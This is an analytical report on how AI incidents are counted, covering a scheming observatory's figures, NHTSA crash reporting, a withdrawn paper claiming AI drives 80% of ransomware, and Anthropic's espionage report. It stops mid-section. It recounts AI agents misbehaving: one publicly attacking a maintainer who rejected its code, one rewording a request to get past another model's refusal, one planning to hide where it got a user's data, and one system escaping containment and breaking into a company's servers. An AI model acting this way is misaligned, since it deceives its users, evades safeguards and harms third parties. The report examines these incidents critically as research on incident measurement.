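The doubling in July doesn't show that incidents were more frequent in summer than in late winter, though July may have been a record for a calendar month. The observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, about ten a day, which is roughly the July rate. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned digest and so a weak source, puts the July count at 306 and the increase at 93.67%, which implies 158 incidents in June. If the 2026 total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged about 230 incidents a month, so June was unusually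 quiet and measuring from it exaggerates the growth.

AI incidents also received a great deal of publicity in July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that escaped containment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on July 22. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on August 6, covers three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models. This news could easily prompt developers to post their own bad experiences. Daily counts would help test this, because publicity about the Hugging Face attack can't explain a rise that began before July 22.

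A change in how posts were classified is harder to rule out for July than for March. A new scoring model, a revised prompt or a longer list of product names could each change the total. The fairest comparison would rescore a random sample of the winter posts with the July pipeline. It would also compare July's incidents with the number of posts that passed the first screening that month, as the March study did.

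Combining the observatory's figures with those of another collection would also be a mistake. AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new incident numbers for May through July, covering AI incidents of every kind. The observatory, which uses a different rule for including events, recorded about twice as many in July alone.

### Does "scheming" claim too much?

Under the observatory's definition, scheming requires both misalignment and covertness. "Scheming-related" is much broader and includes behavior with only one of the two. The scoring rubric never requires both, and even a score of 8 can go to behavior that is just more severe or more clearly strategic. The 698 figure therefore counts scheming-related incidents rather than cases of scheming, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how many meet their full definition.

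| Score out of 9 | Incidents | What the evidence should look like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | Clear, but partial, minor in scope or open to some doubt |
| 6 | 152 | Strong, but limited in scope or severity |
| 7 | 29 | Strong enough to concern a skeptical expert |
| 8 | 1 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert |
| 9 | 0 | The top of the scale |

In the one incident that scored 8, the agent acted openly. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected its code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". This was alarming and clearly went beyond what its owner had asked for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues classify the case as strategic misalignment, one of their scheming-related categories, rather than as scheming itself.

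In other cases, incompetence is at least as good an explanation. When a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it ran the delete command on the user's whole drive instead of a project folder and erased everything, which looks more like a mistake than a plan. Another agent said it had recommended a design because that design would keep it in charge, but it said this only after its user confronted it, so the statement is weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's confession.

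Some transcripts do support the stronger word. A coding agent running Claude asked another model, Gemini, to transcribe a video. When Gemini refused, the agent rewrote its request to present the job as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. In another case, Gemini used a personal detail stored from earlier conversations. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to hide the source, which is better evidence than a later confession.

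Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single incident, and that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most serious harms. They also argue, reasonably, that minor disobedience can be an early warning, as near misses are in aviation. That is a good reason to collect the incidents, but it doesn't justify labeling them all as scheming, the rarest and most frightening kind.

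The label has since become even stronger. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory records a "loss-of-control incident" when the evidence clearly points to scheming or similar behavior. The March study defined a "scheming-related incident" in almost the same way, but it described real loss of control as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The user could still switch the agent off.

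*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog compiled for an evaluation of frontier AI companies, scores each of its 44 incidents separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception, instead of giving it a single dramatic label. The scores show that 25 incidents involved some of both, that five involved active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review, and that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. The compilers chose cases partly because they were interesting, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how often misbehaving agents deceive people. But if the observatory also published these two scores, anyone could count the incidents that were both misaligned and covert and check whether that number is rising.

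### A statistic becomes an incident

The OECD's incident monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. One of its entries, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, covers the news of the observatory's July figure of more than 300 incidents. A language model classified this news as a separate AI incident.

The same thing had happened in the spring, when OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) recorded the study of nearly 700 cases as another single incident. All 15 articles listed there were about that study. The monitor's model classified 14 of them as describing an incident and the other, from The Cool Down, as describing a hazard, because it found no report of direct harm in that article.

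These entries distort the data in both directions. Hundreds of events count as one, while any that also made the news separately may count twice. Entries for statistics and for single events can appear close together, as the Hugging Face attack has its own entry for the same month as the July statistic. The total barely changes, since the monitor adds at least ten entries a day. But an analyst who searched the monitor for loss of control would find summaries of a count listed beside the kind of event being counted.

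The descriptions change too. The observatory stressed that most of its incidents had caused no significant harm, yet the model's explanation for the July entry lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. The March entry, by contrast, understates autonomy. Its title refers to chatbots, and the monitor files the system's task under "Interaction support/chatbots", although many of the cases involved agents that edited files, ran commands or deployed code. Someone counting agent incidents by these labels would leave the entry out.

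A curator can prevent most of this by checking whether each story describes a particular event, as AIID's editors already do, and by storing studies and statistics separately. If the OECD's count of AI incidents rises after the observatory publishes a record figure, part of the rise may be press coverage of that figure, so forecasters would be wrong to treat the two increases as independent evidence.

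## Crash reports on driver assistance and driverless cars

Most records of AI incidents exist because somebody chose to publish a story, a screenshot or a research finding. Since 2021, however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was driving or had been driving shortly before. NHTSA sorts these crashes by what the automation does, regardless of what its maker calls it.

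The requirement comes from Standing General Order 2021-01. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it applies to 106 named companies, including carmakers, parts suppliers and robotaxi operators. Individual drivers and independent dealers don't have to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

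### Two categories and a 30-second window

The order separates SAE Level 2 systems, which require a human driver to pay attention the whole time, from Levels 3 to 5, which count as automated driving systems (ADS).

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) classifies a system as an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and a prototype as an ADS if the finished version is meant to be one. A test car therefore belongs in the ADS category even if its safety driver takes the wheel every few minutes.

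Companies must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. Without this window, a crash would not appear in the data if the system switched off and returned control one second before impact.

The damage that triggers a report differs between the categories:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS |
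|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other property damage | No report | Report the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

These rules come from the third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025. Before then, companies had to report every ADS crash, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Now, if another driver bumps a waiting robotaxi and causes $500 of damage but no injury, nobody needs to report it. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. Both changes reduce the number of ADS reports even if the number of crashes stays the same, so a chart from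 2024 to 2026 would understate growth in ADS crashes.

### One company in both categories

Tesla's product names don't match the categories. Its driver-assistance packages, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both Level 2 because the person in the driver's seat must supervise. Crashes in Tesla's robotaxi service count as ADS crashes. Motorhead (2026) says in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the robotaxis use a modified version of FSD and carried human safety monitors until January 22, 2026. Motorhead is a blogger and a harsh critic of Tesla, but the post's crash counts come from NHTSA's files.

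So two Teslas with closely related software, each with a person in a front seat, could crash at the same junction and be counted in different categories. The difference makes some sense, because the owner of the private car is its driver, while the monitor in the robotaxi backs up a system that Tesla intends to run alone.

The rule depends partly on how a company describes its own intentions. A name that promises autonomy helps sell cars, but classifying a system as ADS means reporting more crashes, so a company could gain by exaggerating autonomy to customers and understating it to the regulator. Companies also confuse the categories honestly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies filed some Level 2 systems as ADS and some ADS as Level 2 under earlier versions of the order. NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

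The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the feature version's name, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the crash narrative. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn from such redacted records. If the version name is missing, a reader may not know whether Autopilot or FSD was running, but the count by category is still correct because both are Level 2.

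### How many self-driving crashes?

The number of crash reports depends mostly on the reporting rule. In May 2026, NHTSA estimated that in an average year it would receive 3,704 reports for Level 2 driver assistance and 5,425 for automated driving systems (ADS), of which 2,810 would be serious enough to require a report within five days. It also expected companies to update 445 of these reports. One could combine these estimates into at least five different totals.

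| What counts as a "self-driving crash" | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| ADS crashes that need a five-day report | 2,810 |
| All reportable ADS crashes | 5,425 |
| Five-day reports, ADS and Level 2 | 6,514 |
| All first reports, ADS and Level 2 | 9,129 |
| Every filing, including updates | 9,574 |

The largest total is 3.4 times the smallest. These figures are estimates made for planning, not counts of reports. NHTSA says its Level 2 estimate matches the reports it has been receiving, but the ADS estimate looks high, since by Motorhead's count the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox have together filed a little over 2,700 reports in five years.

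The totals of 5,425 and 3,704 also don't show that driverless cars crash more than cars with driver assistance, because the reporting rules and fleet sizes differ. The data include a scrape with a parked car if an ADS was driving, but not if a Level 2 system was in use. Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles, while NHTSA's latest recall inquiry into Waymo covers 2,895.

The choice of rule matters even more for Tesla alone. From January to September 2026, Motorhead counted 950 crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was engaged and an air bag deployed, 414 of them off the highway and 536 on it. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had 24 crashes of any severity in the same months. A reporter who treats everything Tesla has sold as "self-driving" would find about 40 times as many crashes as one who counts only cars with nobody in charge inside. Tesla's robotaxis, including those with monitors,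 have had 43 crashes since July 2025.

A crash report doesn't mean the automation was at fault. In October 2026 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The truck turned and its trailer hit the stationary car. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo had to report the crash because a passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries.

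Other failures never become crash reports. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, but Waymo said there were no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing its software fix. Some commenters had asked NHTSA to collect near misses under the order, but it declined because of the extra work for companies.

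### What drivers infer from a name

If a name makes drivers less attentive, it could cause crashes as well as distort how crashes are classified. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, tested part of this idea in a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two names chosen at random from five used for Level 2 systems, so about 800 people judged each name. The interviewers didn't mention the car brands or explain what the systems could do.

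IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey about five names for driver assistance systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be all right to nap with "Autopilot" on, compared with 3% for the others. For every behavior in the survey, including texting and reading a book, the share who thought it was safe was highest for "Autopilot".

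The answers didn't match the technology very well. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that monitored the driver's eyes instead of warning the driver when it detected no hands on the wheel. Yet fewer people thought they could let go of the wheel with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot".

The survey is good evidence that a name alone changes what people expect, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is weaker evidence about crashes, because few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, and owners who have read the manual and heard the car's warnings may behave differently. The survey also predates the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", in which the word in brackets corrects the claim before it.

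### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla made these claims, and still couldn't.

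An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. In its final decision of December 16, 2025, the DMV agreed that the names were misleading and broke state law, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

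Tesla never served a suspension. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. A week later, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, calling it "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026).

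Customers have had less success than the state. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla owners in California pursue class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

Tesla's name changes would make any statistic based on product names unreliable, but they don't affect NHTSA's Level 2 count. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, which pushed owners towards FSD. A chart of crashes by product name would probably show Autopilot becoming safer and FSD more dangerous as drivers switched. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe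 Regulators* (2026) describes the company also backing away from the FSD name in Europe, where it wants approval for the same kind of system.

### Crashes that the maker never hears about

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer within moments of an air bag deploying, but others send nothing useful, so the manufacturer learns of the crash from a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, if at all. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them.

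Suppose two carmakers each have 100 serious Level 2 crashes a year. One receives live data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on customer reports and learns of 20. The company with live data would appear almost five times as dangerous. If the other company then installed live reporting, its reported crashes would surge even if the actual number stayed the same.

Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed its data collection programs to transmit information about crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when investigators contacted it.

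Consumer Reports wants companies that have the technology to monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its rule, replying that companies must already act on information from any source and in any form. That doesn't really answer the objection, since a company can still choose not to collect the information. NHTSA does look for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but analysts still shouldn't rank manufacturers by their number of reports.

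### When a remote worker is driving

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars from a distance. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance, where a person advises the car while it keeps driving itself, from remote driving, where the person steers, brakes and accelerates. Crash reports record this difference inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell what the software did.

Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which, according to their narratives, a remote worker was driving at impact. In four, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still filed all five with its automated system "verified engaged", and in two it left the remote operator out of the field that records who was driving. Only someone who read the narratives would have noticed, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narratives.

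Tesla may well have followed the rules. Under the 30-second window, a system that was driving 25 seconds before a crash counts as engaged even if a person then took over. This stops companies from hiding crashes by disengaging the system early, but it also counts some human driving errors as automated-system crashes. Counting by who controlled the car at impact would reduce Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes to 38. A better form would record whether the system was engaged during the window, who was in control at impact, and how long before impact any takeover happened.

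Motorhead found no remote driving in the reports by Waymo and Zoox. Their cars may still have had remote help, because a worker who only gives advice isn't driving, and a company might not mention the advice. This is a milder version of the problem in the Nate case, where the customer couldn't see whether people or software had done the work. To forecast how many human workers a fleet needs, forecasters would have to know how often each car requests help on ordinary trips and before crashes.

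### Crashes per mile

Calculating a crash rate requires dividing the number of reports by miles driven, but the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. When commenters asked NHTSA to add this requirement, the agency replied that the order is an early-warning system for defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can request mileage when it investigates a company. That is a reasonable way to look for defects, but it leaves the public without the mileage needed to calculate a rate. For instance, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a count of eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. That could be a very good record or a terrible one, depending on how far the cars had driven.

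The companies fill this gap with their own comparisons. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's claim, which compares its cars with human drivers. Restricting the comparison to serious crashes is sensible because human drivers often don't report minor ones. It also matters which human drivers are used for comparison. Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026) covers a study that also found robotaxis safer than people, but the difference varied between cities and was largest in Phoenix. A company could therefore improve its average by expanding mainly in Phoenix, even if its software stayed the same.

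Tesla's comparison is more contentious. The company advertises that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead objects that Tesla's method understates crashes with FSD engaged, and that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Crashes with air bag deployment rose 186% off the highway and 160% on the highway from the first nine months of 2025 to the same period in 2026. Motorhead links this to a shift towards city driving, which is more complex and rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles.

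Going by Motorhead's own figures, the shift toward city driving probably explains very little of any increase in crashes per mile. If the 42% of miles driven off the highway produced 414 crashes and the other 58% produced 536, the rate per mile was only about 7% higher off the highway. Going from 36% to 42% city driving would then raise the overall rate by less than 1%. This calculation is rough, because the mileage is for FSD while the crashes may include some with Autopilot. But if crashes per mile did rise a lot, either they also rose on highways or Tesla became better at detecting crashes.

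A more basic objection is that Tesla's claim compares a human driver using FSD with a human driver without it, so it can't show how safely the software would drive alone. The right evidence for that is the record of Tesla's driverless robotaxis, which had 24 reported crashes in nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million, but many reportable crashes are minor and some are another driver's fault. Motorhead's title says that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. Establishing that would require the human rate for equally minor crashes on the same streets, and those are the crashes that people are least likely to report.

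### What records of software agents lack

Despite these gaps, analysts can use NHTSA's data to answer questions that no collection of agent incidents can. The order names the companies that must report, so an analyst knows which companies' lack of reports is meaningful. It also defines automation by function and requires companies to report whether the system was engaged in each crash, and every change to the rules is dated.

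A similar order for software would need an equivalent of the 30-second window. A time limit alone would work badly, since an agent can delete a database in nine seconds or send a faulty payment that nobody notices for a month. It might be better to require a report whenever the software took or proposed any of the last few actions before the harm, and to have the report state who carried out the final one. The hypothetical refund product Tansy would then count as assistance at the shop where clerks made the payments and as automation at the shop where it paid refunds itself.

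Software vendors could also supply the denominator that the car data lack. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can usually count the agent's runs and could publish that count alongside its incidents.

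## Cyberattacks attributed to AI

After a cyberattack, the attacker has most of the evidence that AI took part, whereas a carmaker can often tell from its own data whether automation was engaged in a crash. An investigator may recover a malicious program from the victim's servers and still not know whether a person or a language model wrote it. The best-known estimate of AI's role in ransomware avoided this problem because it was based on classifying the criminals rather than the attacks.

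Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research center in MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk. MIT took the paper offline about six months later.

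### Eight groups out of ten

Siegel and colleagues claim that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, came from "AI-enabled Threat Actors". They got the first figure by counting every attack by eight ransomware groups that they believed used AI. They don't define "AI-enabled" or show that AI played a part in any particular attack.

The MIT-linked report claiming that AI powers 80% of ransomware cites one source for each ransomware group. Four of these sources are advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025), none of the four mentions AI.

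| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's post on how Cactus was detected and stopped |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on an attack against one firm |
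| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on suspected AI use |

The paper's text and one table give BlackBasta 189 attacks and ALPHV 155, but another table swaps the two figures, which doesn't change the total.

Labeling a whole group is especially unreliable for ransomware, because many groups rent their software to outside criminals. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* explains that LockBit attacks vary significantly in method because so many unconnected affiliates carry them out. One affiliate's use of a chatbot to polish an email is not evidence that the others use AI. If AI had played a part in one in ten attacks by the eight groups, the correct figure would have been 227 attacks, or 8%. The latest LockBit activity in the advisory dates from May 2023, so the advisory couldn't have shown how the group worked in 2024.

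The 80% figure also has a problem with its denominator. Siegel and colleagues describe the 2,811 attacks as all recorded ransomware events, in one place for 2024 and in another for 2023 and 2024 together. But 2,811 is also the exact 2024 total for the "top 10" AI-associated groups in a later table. The 539 attacks outside the 80% are those of Play (340) and Medusa (199), which are both in that table. The 80% is therefore the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out, and it would have been 100% if the researchers had applied their own label consistently.

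According to Check Point Research, part of a cybersecurity company, the ten largest ransomware groups accounted for 71% of attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. If the ten largest groups had a similar share in 2024, there were about 3,960 attacks that year, and the eight groups carried out 57% of them.

The same table undermines the claim of a surge. In 2023 the eight groups carried out 2,262 of the ten groups' 2,751 attacks, or 82%. The AI share fell slightly in 2024 by the paper's method, mainly because LockBit became less active. Because each group's label is fixed, the share depends only on how many attacks each group carries out and would not reflect a real increase in their use of AI.

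### Stricter rules

The result depends almost entirely on how much evidence a group needs before all its attacks count.

| Rule | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten groups called AI-associated | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight groups called AI-enabled | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| Those eight, minus the four that rest on CISA advisories | 565 | 20.1% |
| Only groups whose source has AI in its title (Akira and FunkSec) | 388 | 13.8% |
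| Only FunkSec | 74 | 2.6% |

FunkSec has the best evidence of the eight, but it is still thin. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concludes that its operators "appear to use AI-assisted malware development". That means AI probably helped write the software, as it now helps most programmers, but it doesn't imply that AI chose a victim or ran an attack.

FunkSec's attack numbers are also doubtful. Check Point found that many of its leaked datasets were recycled from earlier campaigns, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that none of the victims it described had publicly confirmed an attack. Check Point says FunkSec emerged in late 2024, yet Siegel and colleagues list 34 FunkSec attacks for 2023. They also list 117 attacks in 2023 by RansomHub, which began in February 2024 according to CISA's *#StopRansomware*. RansomHub previously operated under other names, which may explain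 its 2023 figure.

The one ransomware group for which the paper cites direct evidence of AI use carried out 2.6% of the attacks. That figure is not a corrected estimate of how often ransomware gangs used AI, because the other groups may have used it without leaving any trace. The data are compatible with almost any true share of attacks involving AI, including 80%.

The paper often treats ordinary automation as AI. It calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, "AI-powered", and attributes "AI-like features" to the Emotet and Ryuk malware families. A definition that broad would cover almost any modern malware.

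### From "threat actors" to "agentic AI"

The wording became stronger each time someone repeated the figure, starting within the paper. The analysis attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", a claim about the criminals. The executive summary changes this to a claim about the attacks, and the subtitle calls them "AI-Driven".

In the second quarter of 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) said that 80% of ransomware attacks "are now powered by AI". MIT Sloan then published an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) said that adversaries used AI "80.8% of the time".

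By September, the label implied full autonomy. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that attackers were deploying "agentic AI systems" that could run whole campaigns. The executive summary had already described AI as automating entire attack sequences with little human involvement, but the count of 2,272 doesn't measure autonomy. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, made a different mistake by treating the remaining attacks, which were by Play and Medusa, as free of AI.

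Like the coverage of Gartner's 130 vendors, these articles all rely on a single estimate. MIT's name made the figure look like independent academic research, although a vendor's employees had co-written the paper and no journal had reviewed it.

### Criticism and withdrawal

In late October 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He tracks many of the groups named in it and said the claims about them were unsupported and untrue. For example, the paper describes REvil as using AI to set ransom demands. Beaumont replied that the claim was in none of the cited sources, and that REvil was operating before the generative AI boom.

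Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, identified the central error, which was that the paper counted any group known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". He added that the paper never explained how this use was known, and that several of the groups it describes as using AI had disbanded before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. The point about disbanded groups damages the paper's credibility more than its 80% figure, because the paper cites those groups as examples of AI-powered features and they are not among the eight whose attacks make up the 80%.

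The critics' experience is limited evidence. Beaumont said that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other professional investigators agreed. They would probably notice an AI agent running an attack inside a victim's network, but would be much less likely to notice that a criminal had used a chatbot to write the ransom note.

Critics also objected to the authors' commercial interests. The title page openly names Safe Security as the employer of two authors. But Gooding notes that the company sells an AI-driven product, that the paper urges organizations to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, and that it cites Safe's own marketing. The MIT center is a consortium whose corporate members pay to take part, and Gooding criticizes the lack of transparency about funding and review. Techzine adds that two MIT professors sat on Safe's board and that the company funded the collaboration.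 These ties don't prove that anyone skewed the figure on purpose, but they are a reason to ask for the underlying data, which the authors never published.

By October 31, MIT had removed the paper. Siegel said that he and his colleagues were working on an updated version, and that the main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, someone should find a way to measure it, and companies can prepare now. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports his reply and interprets it to mean that the paper never asserted a definitive global percentage, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*.

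MIT Sloan also rewrote its article. Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* keeps the advice but drops the statistic, with an editor's note, still there in May 2026, that the paper "is being updated". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of 2025, doesn't mention the paper or a revision. It describes a different study by the center's researchers, based on more than 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents from 2023 to 2025. That collection isn't a complete count either, but it gives some idea of how few cases were documented.

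### Anthropic's espionage report

Two weeks after MIT removed the paper, Anthropic published much stronger evidence about a single operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

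Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work within one campaign. The similar ransomware figure from Siegel and colleagues came from counting attacks. Even if Anthropic's estimate is exactly right, it can't show what fraction of the world's cyberattacks involve AI.

People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, set up the operation, and stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, for example to approve the move to a more intrusive stage or to decide what data to take. On the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, this is roughly level 4, with the user as approver. The system's independence was also limited because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results.

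The hackers' requests went through Anthropic's own service, so it could see far more than an outside investigator, but nobody else could examine those records. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had released no technical indicators that would let others look for the same intruders or confirm the account. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90% figure, which could change a great deal depending on whether one counts commands, hours or completed tasks. It had to correct its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. Some critics suspected the report was marketing, since Anthropic sells AI and recommended using it for defense.

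These are good reasons to treat the percentage as approximate, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign took place or that AI did much of the work. A company gains little by inventing a story in which its own product helps spies, and the report includes failures that make the product look less capable.

### Evidence from individual attacks

In 2025, reports based on actual incidents described a much more limited role for AI. Gooding contrasts the MIT paper with that year's threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which described criminals using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and sorting stolen data. Verizon's 2025 data breach report found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches but no evidence that AI was orchestrating it. Demonstrations were also easy to mistake for real attacks. The security company ESET thought it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in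 the wild, but Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that the program was a prototype built by academics.

*Beyond the Hype*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, offers an economic reason why cybercriminals might have been slow to adopt AI. Most of them follow others rather than innovate, and they have little reason to change a method that still makes money. By the same reasoning, they could adopt AI quickly once it makes attacks cheaper or more profitable, so the argument is a poor basis for assuming that they still avoid it.

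In July 2026, the security company Sysdig published its findings on an operation called JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that an AI agent carried out the intrusion autonomously after the initial deployment. Sysdig believes this was the first documented ransomware operation of its kind. Sysdig's label describes what the software did in one event, the kind of evidence the MIT paper lacked. In the same month, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face's servers without any criminal directing it. After these two cases, it is no longer reasonable to argue that current AI systems cannot run an attack.

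The documented cases don't show how common AI-run attacks are. "First documented" means only that investigators found and published a case, and an attack that nobody traces to an agent is recorded as ordinary ransomware. Check Point reports record levels of ransomware in the third quarter of 2026, but a total that doesn't separate attacks by AI use can't show whether AI caused the rise. The 80% figure for 2024 was baseless, but that doesn't mean AI-run attacks are rare now. A forecaster who discards the figure should go back to being uncertain rather than replace it with zero or 2.6%.

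A useful estimate of the share of attacks run by AI would come from a random sample, with investigators recording what AI did in each attack, what people decided and the evidence for both. Many of the answers would probably be "unknown". Suppose investigators examine 100 attacks, confirm that an AI agent ran 5, rule it out for 35 and can't tell for the other 60. The share of AI-run attacks in the sample is then between 5% and 65%. Reporting only the 5% would treat every undetermined case as human work, the opposite of the MIT paper's error.

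AI companies could narrow that range because they have records that incident investigators lack. If investigators gave a provider the time and target of each sampled attack, the provider could search its logs for matching activity. A match would be strong evidence, but finding none would prove much less, since attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log.

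## Surveys of how many firms use AI agents

An incident rate needs a denominator, and surveys of how many firms use agents are the obvious source. For 2025 alone, their estimates ranged from 17% to 81%. Survey estimates of plain "AI" use vary at least as much, so the vagueness of the word "agent" probably doesn't explain the whole spread.

### One question, three wordings

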